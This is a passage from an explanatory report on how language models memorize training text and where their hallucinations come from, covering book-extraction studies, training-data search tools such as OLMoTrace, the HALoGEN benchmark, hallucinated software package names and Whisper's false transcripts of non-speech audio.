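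Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the original finding in *Train Once, Answer All*. They trained a version of OLMo 2 with 1.5 billion weights and ran ten experiments in the same training run to save money. Their model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences exactly, although it had never seen them in that exact form. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 40 percent because the two teams used different models and training data. The replication strengthens the evidence for the basic effect, but it doesn't show that models can complete long texts without having seen something very similar.

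### The dispute over five-word matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) made a much larger claim. It tested adapted versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books and reported that the models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Its lead author is not the Liu of the retraining experiment.

The percentage, which the researchers call book memorization coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of five or more words. To measure it, they divided each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had the model write 100 versions of every excerpt from a summary. They counted matching runs from anywhere in the book, not just from the excerpt being summarized.

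Cooper published a detailed criticism in September, after people considering copyright lawsuits had asked him about the results. His first objection is to counting matches as short as five words, far below the usual 37, because a run such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. With 100 versions of every excerpt, the models also write about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which makes chance matches more likely. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 percent, although no single version contained a run of more than 20 words from its excerpt.

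His other main objection is that the summaries supply names, events and sometimes wording from the excerpt. The researchers discarded matches that repeated five words in a row from the summary, but a model can also combine words scattered through it. In Cooper's hypothetical example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip to the marsh, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". If those eight words are in the book, they count as memorized. Cooper faults the researchers for not running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would show how much coverage arises in these ways.

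Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues appear not to have replied to Cooper directly, but the current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes the distribution of match lengths, which he had found missing. In the two main sets of experiments, average coverage was 48.5 and 35.2 percent, and runs of five to nine words made up 76.6 and 89.8 percent of that coverage. If we count only runs of ten words or more, coverage falls to roughly 11 and 4 percent of a book.

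The current version also estimates how much coverage occurs by chance. Two unrelated books cover 0.9 percent of each other on average, while text that a model wrote for one book covers 11.1 percent of an unrelated one. Chance could therefore explain between a fifth and a third of average coverage. But this comparison doesn't address Cooper's point about the summaries, because a summary of one book doesn't supply the names and events of another.

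The evidence therefore supports extensive memorization of some books, but not the claim that the models can reproduce nearly all of a typical book, or even of the books with the highest scores. For GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words cover 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a summary can plausibly explain. Cooper accepts the long runs, including one of about 460 words, as genuine extraction.

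### How much of a book can come out

The most careful figures for books come from the 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They counted the 50-token ending of a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing it, then calculated what share of each book these endings covered.

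Their controls suggest that this threshold produces very few false positives. They ran the same procedure on the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which the Llama models couldn't have seen. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the highest probability for any passage was about one in 10 quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could complete only a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, both of which are widely available online.

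The results vary widely by book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and its coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books. Yet it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta.

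| Model | Book | Share with probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
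| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data is weak evidence that a model can recite it. Recall also varies among models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce about 4 and 6 percent. Models tend to reproduce much more of popular books than of obscure ones, probably because the web is full of quotations from popular books.

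These figures don't give a rate for books in general, because the researchers picked only half of the 200 books at random. The other half includes bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who are suing Meta. Lemley once represented Meta in that lawsuit, as he and Cooper disclose, though the findings on *Harry Potter* don't favor the company.

Reproducing a book in 50-token pieces is different from writing it out, because the model must be given the 50 tokens before each piece. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the opening chapter and the chapter headings, and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. They describe this as an extreme case, and most of the other books they tested would not be reproduced this way. According to Cooper, production models also contain long passages of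 copyrighted books.

### Accurate recall with wrong words

The model's copy of *Harry Potter* scored 0.992 for similarity to the Books3 text, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If we read the score as the share of matching words, about 600 of the book's 77,000 words differ. Most of the differences are trivial, such as spacing, capital letters and italics markers. But the model writes "Mom" where the Books3 copy has "Mum", and it occasionally skips a single-line paragraph.

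A passage like this is both an extraction and a misquotation. Hundreds of matching words show that the model did not make up the scene at King's Cross station in which Ginny Weasley spots Harry, but someone who copied the model's version into an essay would misquote the book. Such errors hardly matter in a novel, but a single skipped line in a contract or a dosage instruction could reverse the meaning. A fact-checker who compared the output with the source would classify it as a hallucination, even though a copyright lawyer would consider it a copy.

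A word that looks wrong may still be memorized text. "Mom" could come from another edition of the book, in which case the model is mixing two sources that are each correct. To check, a researcher would have to compare the output with every edition in the training data.

Tests that require exact matches miss a good deal of memorized text because models can reproduce it with small errors. When Cooper and colleagues also counted endings that differed from the original by up to five tokens out of 50, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B would produce within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3 to 18.7 percent. About a third of the text that someone could realistically extract from the model would therefore contain small mistakes.

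### Reproduction in ordinary use

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested chatbots on ordinary requests, which rarely involve pasting in half a page of a novel and asking for the rest. They gave chatbots 3,696 prompts for things like letters, tutorials, essays and short stories, and searched for the output in 10 terabytes of text from the web. On average, 8 to 15 percent of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. The rates were similar in two collections of real conversations.

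Fifty characters is eight or nine words, about a quarter to a third of the length that extraction studies require, and many strings that short are stock phrases. Only about 2.5 percent of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. The longest match came from a request for a tutorial on setting up the web server Nginx. There are a limited number of ways to explain how to install a program, and explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did. Responses to requests for encyclopedia entries overlapped by an average of more than 27 percent.

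To find out how much of this is memory, Aerni and colleagues compared the chatbots with people. For short stories and simple explanations, more than half of the human texts contained no match, while for some models half of the outputs had an overlap of 7.5 percent or more. Film reviews were an exception, because some human reviewers had plagiarized. The researchers also asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. This rough matched comparison suggests that about half of the overlap for those events comes from ordinary news language that a model would write anyway.

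The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old. Its headline figure may also include false positives, given the later work on short endings. OLMo 2's false positive rate was about a quarter for 10-token endings, and strings of 50 characters are not much longer, though that rate can't simply be applied to other models and kinds of text. The study must also have missed some genuine copies, because its web collection ended in March 2022 and contained no private sources.

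For a few prompts, nearly the whole output was text already online, often from several pages. When it came from several pages, a reader who searched for the whole output would find no source and might assume that the model had composed it. Aerni and colleagues found that asking for creativity reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional very long copied passages.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

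A model that fails to reproduce a text in one test may still have memorized it, so similar text in its output isn't necessarily an invention. Studies of books show this. With 50-token prefixes, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B. With 800-token prefixes, they extracted nearly 80 percent, so the shorter prefixes alone would have missed most of what the model had memorized. On the project's website, *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues stress that their claims depend entirely on the measurement procedure.

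A memorized passage can also be too improbable to appear. If a passage has a probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage with a probability of 0.1 percent will appear at least once in 3,000 attempts about 95 percent of the time. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, reaching the same likelihood takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. This is why the model would write out only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly within 100,000 attempts, even though it had memorized 68.5 percent of the book, judged by comparison with the newer book. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts.

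False negatives are even more likely with chatbots because, as Cooper points out, post-trained models rarely reproduce training text under the standard test, though the text may still be in the weights. Researchers accept all these sources of false negatives because they consider a false claim of memorization the worse mistake, so their figures are best read as minimums.

That caution suits copyright cases, where the question is usually whether a model can reproduce a long passage. It is less helpful for tracing the source of a hallucination. A wrong date, a false diagnosis or the name of a nonexistent court case is usually a few tokens long, so even a perfect match with a training text could be a coincidence. A model can also learn a false statement from a website and repeat it in different words, leaving no matching string to extract. For short claims like these, researchers need to look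 for the statement in the training data.

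## Searching training data for hallucinated content

Searching the training data for a hallucinated name or date comes closer than any other method to measuring how often hallucinations have a source. It works best when the developer has published the training data. Otherwise, researchers have to search a similar collection.

### How to search trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so researchers sort it in advance. They build a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that begins there. For a corpus that consists only of "the cat sat on the mat", the list has six entries:

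1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Sorting puts all occurrences of a string next to each other. To find "the", the software looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the string belongs in, and repeats with that half. Each step halves the list, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. Here the search ends at entries 5 and 6, so "the" occurs twice, and those entries give its positions.

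A failed search still shows how much of a phrase the corpus contains. "The dog" isn't in the corpus, but it would sort between entries 5 and 6. The longest opening part of the phrase that the corpus contains must begin one of those two entries, and both share only "the" with it. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point in a model's output.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe a public tool that works this way. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its OLMo models together with their training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. Once the model has answered a question, OLMoTrace processes the answer in five steps:

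1. From every token of the answer, it looks up the longest string that appears word for word in the training data. Strings may not run past the end of a sentence or line, and it drops any string that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive strings, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies the frequencies of a string's tokens in the training data, so long strings and rare words come out on top.
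3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each string.
4. It merges overlapping strings, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the question and answer, then highlights the strings in the answer, with brighter colours for those from more relevant documents.

In a test with 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens. The speed depends mainly on the disks. The index has 12 parts, and each token takes 40 search steps with two disk reads per part, or 960 reads in total. At 80,000 reads a second, a 100-token answer takes 1.2 seconds. Willison reports that Ai2 has since extended the tool to its newer Olmo 3 models, which were trained on 9.3 trillion tokens according to InfoQ (2025).

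Many matches have little to do with the question. GPT-4o judged the top document relevant in 63 percent of cases. *Meet OLMoTrace*, an article in the newsletter The AI Economy, describes a question about Microsoft's 50th anniversary that brought up a document about the Soviet Union. A match also does not show that a statement is true.

OLMoTrace has helped its developers at Ai2 explain at least one hallucination. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* describes an example from Ai2's blog in which the 13B version of OLMo 2 wrongly claimed that its knowledge ended in August 2023, and Ai2 found the claim in the post-training data. Ai2 then removed examples that mentioned a cutoff date from the larger model's post-training data, according to its *OLMo 2 32B* (2025). The dates came from synthetic data written by other language models. August 2023 was presumably the correct cutoff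 for one of those models, and OLMo learned to repeat it as its own.

### HALoGEN

HALoGEN, a benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to trace hallucinations. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts from nine tasks and collected about 150,000 answers. The models, all now old, included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and several versions of Llama, Mistral and OLMo. Software split each answer into separate claims, such as a single fact or a software package's name, and checked each one against a source chosen for the task.

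The table shows the average share of claims that failed the check, excluding answers in which the model declined. For the impossible meetings, it shows how often a model described the meeting.

| Task | Prompts | What counts as a hallucination | GPT-4 | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 1,085 | A package missing from Python's public index and documentation | 4% | 0–7% |
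| Summarizing news | 1,278 | A statement the article doesn't support | 3% | 2–70% |
| Simplifying text | 1,000 | A statement the original doesn't support | 5% | 5–47% |
| Writing biographies | 682 | A statement the reference source doesn't support | 13% | 13–69% |
| Yes-or-no questions with a justification | 1,500 | A wrong answer or false justification | 86% | 39–89% |
| Counting questions | 1,014 | A wrong number or list item | 63% | 63–94% |
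| Finding references for false claims | 1,780 | A title missing from the database Semantic Scholar | 33% | 33–78% |
| Listing more items than exist | 1,084 | An item that doesn't fit | 65% | 65–92% |
| Describing meetings between people who never lived at the same time | 1,500 | Describing the meeting | 0% | 0–87% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary use because many of the prompts are designed to induce errors. The yes-or-no questions, for example, come in three sets, and within each set the correct answer is always the same. A model that tends towards the other answer gets nearly all of them wrong, which helps explain GPT-4's 86 percent rate. The lowest rates are also uncertain because a language model checked the summaries, and it agreed with human annotators on only 91 of 100 sampled statements. At that error rate, many of the statements it flagged in GPT-4's summaries could have been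 fine.

To find out where the errors came from, Ravichander and colleagues searched text collections for a selection of them and defined three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the training data contained the false statement, or contained a statement that became false out of context.
- Type C: the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

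Type B covers learned falsehoods and some misplaced recall, and Type C is a kind of invention. Type A is harder to place because it doesn't identify the source of the wrong answer. If a model trained on both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and websites claiming he was born in Kenya answers "Kenya", the error could be both Type A and Type B. If the data contained only the news reports, "Kenya" would be an invention by this report's definition, but the benchmark would still classify it as Type A. Counting only Type C errors can therefore miss some inventions.

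### Hallucinated software packages

Python programs rely heavily on packages, bundles of code that other people have written and shared. Most are available from the Python Package Index (PyPI), so software can check automatically whether a package exists. Ravichander and colleagues searched three text collections for the names of nonexistent packages that eight models had generated. The last column shows 95 percent intervals calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

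| Model | Collection searched | Names found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 | 38% | 28–50% |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 | 43% | 31–57% |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 | 45% | 33–58% |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 | 51% | 39–63% |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 | 72% | 54–85% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 | 42% | 28–58% |
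| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 | 52% | 33–70% |

In total, 176 of 367 names, or 48 percent, were in the collections. A name counts once for each model that used it, however often that model did. Llama 3 70B named missing packages 100 times but used only 29 different names, so the share of its errors with a match could be quite different from 72 percent. The difference between OLMo and Llama 3 70B is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the other differences could be.

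Only OLMo's row comes from a search of the model's own training data. C4, a collection of web pages, stands in for the undisclosed data of Llama 2 and 3. OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data, stands in for that of the newer GPT models. These stand-ins probably miss many sources, because developers also train on large collections of code, where obscure package names are much more common than on ordinary web pages.

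Chance matches push the figures the other way. One of the names that Llama 2 13B used is "container", which any large collection of English text will contain. "My_class" is the sort of name that programmers and models both choose without copying it from anyone. These strings are a few tokens long, far below the 50 tokens that extraction studies usually require. A matched comparison would show how many of the matches mean anything: researchers could search for equally natural names that no model had produced. If a share *b* of those control names were also in the corpus, the share of hallucinated names that really came from it would be roughly:

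(share found − b) / (1 − b)

If 20 percent of the control names were in Dolma, the share for OLMo would fall from 38 to about 23 percent. Ravichander and colleagues report no such control, so the size of the correction is unknown.

### Real modules counted as hallucinations

Many of the supposedly hallucinated names are real module names. The researchers took them from import statements, the lines of a program that load a module, and looked them up in an index of packages, but a module and the package containing it often have different names. A program that controls Microsoft Office can correctly import "win32com", but the package on PyPI is called "pywin32". The module "rest_framework" is in the package "djangorestframework".

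The benchmark's published examples suggest that this is a serious problem for the highest figures. None of the five names listed for Llama 3 70B or the five for GPT-4 is an invention, and most aren't errors. Llama 3 70B's are "yourapp", "eth_sig_util", "pythoncom", "turtlebot3_msgs" and "moveit_commander". The first is a placeholder that the user should replace, and the other four are real modules, two of them from the robotics system ROS, which distributes most of its packages outside PyPI. GPT-4's examples are also four real modules and one placeholder, "old_module".

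Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents for five names per model and found much the same thing. Some names belonged to files inside someone's own project or to packages listed under a different name on PyPI. Others were outdated packages, parts of a larger package, or names from programs in another language. As a model gets better at naming real packages, checking errors of this kind are likely to make up a larger share of its remaining "hallucinations". That could explain why the largest Llama model has the highest share of matches.

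Rechecking package names lowered the hallucination rates in Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) by about a fifth. The study covers 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Earlier versions had counted the import names of real packages as hallucinations. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names again on PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. For Claude Haiku 4.5, hallucinated mentions dropped from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were names of real modules. The corrected rates are between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of all package mentions.

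The share of real modules could be even higher in HALoGEN, because all of its names came from import statements, whereas Churilov also counted installation commands. HALoGEN's 38 to 72 percent therefore can't serve as an estimate of how often models repeat false package names from their training data. The figures do show that many strings an automatic checker rejects have a source in that data, and that the model used a good number of them correctly.

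### Deleted packages and other languages

If models learned the names of nonexistent packages from real code, two likely sources are deleted packages and packages for another programming language. Spracklen and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *We Have a Package for You!*. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, and 19.7 percent of the packages named did not exist. They collected the names from installation commands and by asking the models which packages the code required. This reduces confusion between modules and packages, although a model can still answer with a module name.

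Of the 76,489 different Python package names that the models hallucinated, only 133 (0.17 percent) belonged to packages that had been available between 2020 and 2022 and were later deleted from PyPI, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Another 6,705 names (8.7 percent) were valid JavaScript packages. Eight other package collections, including those for R, Rust and Ruby, together accounted for less than 1 percent.

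Even the 8.7 percent probably overestimates confusion between languages. Npm holds about five million packages, so a plausible Python name that a model makes up will sometimes match one of them by chance. When all three figures are added, at most about 10 percent of names match an entry in some list of real packages, compared with the 48 percent that Ravichander and colleagues found in text. Both results can be true because web pages and code also contain placeholders, private modules and function names that never appear in a package list.

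A name that several models hallucinate is a better candidate for a learned falsehood, because developers train on much of the same web text. But in Spracklen and colleagues' data, only one of the 16 models produced each of 81 percent of the hallucinated names, even though some of the models belonged to the same family. Churilov found that five newer models all produced the same 104 names, out of 2,282. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped the most, sharing 344 of their combined 1,005 names.

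Churilov suggests that the models produce the same names either because they were trained on the same mistaken tutorials or because they follow the same naming patterns. "@ember/service" shows how both explanations can apply at once. A program that uses the Ember framework can import a module by that name, but nobody can install it separately because it comes with Ember's main package. A model that turns the import line into an installation command uses a correct string in the wrong place. More than half of the 104 names differ from a registered package's name by a single character, which could be a copied misspelling or a small mistake by the model. Searching an open corpus for the 104 names, and for names that only one model produced, would help distinguish these explanations.

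### Meetings, senators and simplified text

The searches found a source for hallucinated package names much more often than for other kinds of hallucination, because programmers use so many private and temporary package names. For the other kinds, some searches found the correct fact instead.

When models described meetings that never happened, their answers almost never had a source. Ravichander and colleagues asked about the "famous meeting" between two people whose lifetimes didn't overlap, then traced 100 false answers each from OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They counted an error as Type B if both names appeared anywhere in the same document. This rule is generous, because a long list of famous people would qualify, yet they rarely found such a document. Even allowing for different spellings of the names, this is good evidence that the models invented the meetings. The prompt supplied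 the idea of the meeting, so a model could produce it without a source.

The details of such a story can still come from training data. When asked about a meeting between the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, Falcon 40B answered that they had met in the early 1960s as television writers and later wrote the play *Fun City* together. Stefani was a Catholic missionary who died in 1930, three years before Rivers was born. But Rivers did co-write a play called *Fun City*. A search for the two names would find no source for the meeting, and it would not show that the model had recalled the play correctly.

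For questions about US senators, the training data usually contained the right answer. The questions asked whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, using only combinations that no senator matched. Models often answered yes and named someone. For example, Mixtral named John Breckinridge when asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers traced 500 such errors for each of six models. For the Llama models, C4 commonly included a Wikipedia article with the senator's real education.

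More data about senators would therefore probably not prevent most of these errors. The prompt required the model to answer yes or no before giving a name, and once a model has written "yes", any name it adds will be wrong. The search may have missed some falsehoods the model learned from its training data, because the researchers read only ten documents for each false combination.

Hallucinations in summaries usually originate in the prompt. Of 100 hallucinated statements from the better models, 83 garbled something in the article and 17 added something new. OLMo produced 11 of the 17, so the researchers examined another 50 of its errors and found that 46 percent were additions, often of dates or times. For each addition they could check, they read ten related documents from the training data, and they found no support for any of them. OLMo probably invented these additions, though a sample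 of ten documents can't rule out a source elsewhere in the training data.

Simplified text appeared to produce the opposite result. Of the 100 hallucinated statements Ravichander and colleagues examined, 49 contained a term they could look up, and 65 percent of those terms were in the pretraining data. With so few samples, the 95 percent interval runs from 51 to 77 percent. The larger problem is that they searched for the term rather than the statement. If a model changes "stroke" to "heart attack", the corpus will contain "heart attack" thousands of times, but that doesn't mean the model copied the mistake. The 65 percent is therefore not comparable with the result for meetings, where the researchers looked for a link between two names.

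### Can word counts predict hallucinations?

Researchers can also use a corpus index less directly, by counting how often the words of a question or answer occur in the training data. A model should make more mistakes on a subject if its training data contains little text about it. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two RedPajama models, whose 1.3-trillion-token training corpus is public. The models answered questions from three standard collections, and the researchers counted how often the corpus contained sequences of one to five tokens from the questions, sequences of one or two tokens from the answers, and the complete answers.

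Counts of how often wording appeared in the training data were weak predictors of whether an answer was correct. A common measure of a predictor is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with guessing at 50 percent. For general-knowledge questions, the frequency of a question's wording reached about 60 percent. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor throughout.

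Answers that were very common in the corpus were often wrong, probably because the model had fallen back on a stock phrase. Among less common answers, the more frequent ones were more likely to be right. Rare and extremely common answers can therefore both be warning signs, which makes a simple frequency cutoff unreliable.

Combining the counts with the model's probabilities helped a little. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers to trivia questions, a simple decision tree classified 78.1 percent correctly using both and 77.3 percent using probabilities alone. On questions that people had typed into Google, adding the counts raised accuracy from 58.8 to 72.7 percent, but a single cutoff on the model's probability already reached 64.2 percent, and the results varied widely between runs. The counts were also useful for detecting cases in which the model wrote "Q:" instead of an answer,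 which is a formatting failure rather than a false claim.

Zhang and colleagues found that 21 percent of four-token sequences and 44 percent of five-token sequences in the Google questions did not occur even once in the corpus's 1.3 trillion tokens. One missing sequence was "asked king to send him", which is ordinary English. Because new combinations of words are common, the lack of an exact match is poor evidence that a statement is false. HKUST Library nevertheless describes OLMoTrace as revealing potential hallucinations by flagging text without matches, an approach that would lead users to suspect many correct sentences.

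### From a match to a cause

Liu, Blanton and colleagues, who developed OLMoTrace, warn users not to treat the documents it retrieves as causes of a model's output, or even as evidence for it. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* claims much more for the tool, reporting that it lets users determine whether an answer comes from memorized knowledge, creative combination or hallucination.

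Anthropic traced Claude's answer to 36 + 59 to calculations inside the model. GeekWire reports that Ai2 then found the same sum, with the answer 95, several times in OLMo's training data, and suggests that a model may have repeated the answer instead of working it out. But finding the sum in OLMo's data doesn't show how Claude got its answer. It doesn't show how OLMo would get it either, because a model that can add would write 95 whether or not it had seen that sum. Similarly, Pythia completed its list of medical abbreviations before it had seen the list in training.

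A training text can also cause an error without matching it. A model trained on the sentence "the bridge opened two years after the war" may link it to the wrong war and give a wrong year that appears in no document. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses facts that the data only implies.

A match in the training data is stronger evidence of memorization for a specific wrong answer than for a correct sum. A model could arrive at 95 in many ways, but it has few reasons to claim that its knowledge ends in August 2023. Removing the suspected text and retraining the model is a stronger test. Methods that estimate each document's influence from the model's gradients avoid retraining, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

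To correct the cutoff date, Ai2 removed the examples before post-training the 32B model, which comes close to such a test. If that model never gives August 2023 as its cutoff, the examples probably caused the 13B model's mistake. However, the two models also differ in size and in other parts of their training. To isolate the cause, Ai2 would have to repeat the 13B model's post-training with only those examples removed.

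## What models produce when the input gives them little to go on

A corpus search starts from a single output. Researchers can also give a model almost nothing to work from, such as a recording of an engine or a bare request for a story, and count the outputs over thousands of attempts. Because the input explains little of the output, anything that keeps recurring must be due mostly to the model's training.

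### Speech recognition without speech

Whisper is OpenAI's speech recognition model. Its encoder turns sound into numbers, and its decoder writes text token by token from those numbers and the text it has already written. If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 non-speech clips. Most came from four public sound collections, from which the researchers removed everything labelled as speech, voices, singing or music. They also added silence and artificial noise. They set the language to English and had Whisper always pick the most likely token. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 clips, or 40.3 percent.

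It produced 41,231 different transcripts, but just 1,270 of them accounted for two thirds of the total. The table shows the six most common and a few rarer ones.

| Transcript | Share of all false transcripts |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| the | 2.50% |
| you | 2.24% |
| meow | 0.48% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% |
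| subtitles by steamteamextra | 0.03% |
| hello everyone welcome to my channel | 0.02% |

These phrases recurred across different recordings, and the sound had limited influence on the wording. When the researchers shortened or extended 200 of the clips, only 18 to 31 percent of the resulting false transcripts matched the one for the original clip.

Barański and colleagues infer from phrases like "thanks for watching" that Whisper trained on video transcripts. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the training data isn't public. The inference is strong for the credit line of Amara, a website where volunteers subtitle videos, because the line appears on screen but is almost never spoken. It tends to appear when nobody is speaking, so a model trained on subtitle files and their soundtracks could easily learn to write it over music or silence, which would make it misplaced recall. The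 inference is much weaker for "thank you" and "so", which are common in any kind of speech.

Phrases in other languages also support the video explanation. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) merged four public lists into one of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. The merged list includes the Malay for "thanks for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued".

### What the remedies reveal about the cause

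The simplest remedy is to delete known phrases from the transcript. Barański and colleagues listed those that had appeared more than four times and were unusual in ordinary English, so that the software wouldn't delete a genuine "thank you". They also removed loops, in which Whisper keeps repeating a fragment. On speech recordings with added noise, the word error rate fell from 104.8 to 17.1 percent. (It can exceed 100 percent because every invented word counts as an error.) Much of that gain may come from removing the loops. A separate detector that cut out the non-speech parts before transcription reduced the error rate to 8.0 percent, and the two methods together reduced it to 6.5 percent.

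Phrase lists work badly on their own. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) made a list from 1,200 clips and tested it on others from the same collection. The share of clips with a false transcript fell only from 44.25 to 38.75 percent. A longer list would catch more, but a third of the false transcripts that Barański and colleagues collected occurred only once.

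Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had more success by changing the decoder's internal activity. They compared non-speech clips for which Whisper wrote text with those for which it wrote nothing, and found the few directions in which the activity differed most. Subtracting the activity along those directions during transcription reduced false transcripts from 31.31 to 2.44 percent, averaged over three model sizes and three sound collections, although they had derived the directions from only one of the collections. But large-v3 then rejected about one in ten recordings of clear speech. When they applied the change only to recordings that Whisper already rated as possibly free of speech, it rejected 2.9 percent of the clear speech, and the average rate of false transcripts was 3.74 percent.

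The same correction works for both barking dogs and jackhammers, which suggests a general failure to stop writing. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) cites similar evidence from Wang and colleagues, who attributed over 75 percent of large-v3's hallucinations to 3 of 20 attention heads, components that control which information the decoder draws on. Whisper's false transcripts therefore seem to have two causes: the decoder fails to stay silent, and its training then determines which words it writes.

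Zolkepli tested the second part on 4,421 clips in which a detector found no voice. Of large-v3's transcripts of these clips, 53.6 percent exactly matched a phrase on the list, compared with roughly 18 to 22 percent for clips with speech. The comparison is a little circular, since most of the list comes from Barański and colleagues, who ran the same model largely on the sound collection that supplied most of Zolkepli's clips. However, the smaller "turbo" version of Whisper matched the list even more often, at 72.1 percent.

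Zolkepli also trained large-v3 further on non-speech clips with empty transcripts. In most runs this reduced false text only slightly, and the model recognized fewer of the listed phrases when a voice really spoke them. Zolkepli then added 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking those phrases. In 33 pairs of training runs, adding them reduced false text in 31 and improved recognition of the spoken phrases in 32. The best version wrote words on 47.8 percent of the voice-free clips, down from 99.9 percent. The starting rate is so high because Zolkepli had selected clips on which Whisper failed.

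These results fit the idea that Whisper learned the phrases without the matching sound, and that examples with the right sound partly correct this. But the added clips also cut the share of empty transcripts in the training set from 77 to 47 percent, so adding any other speech might have helped as much. Zolkepli didn't test this.

### Translations unrelated to the source

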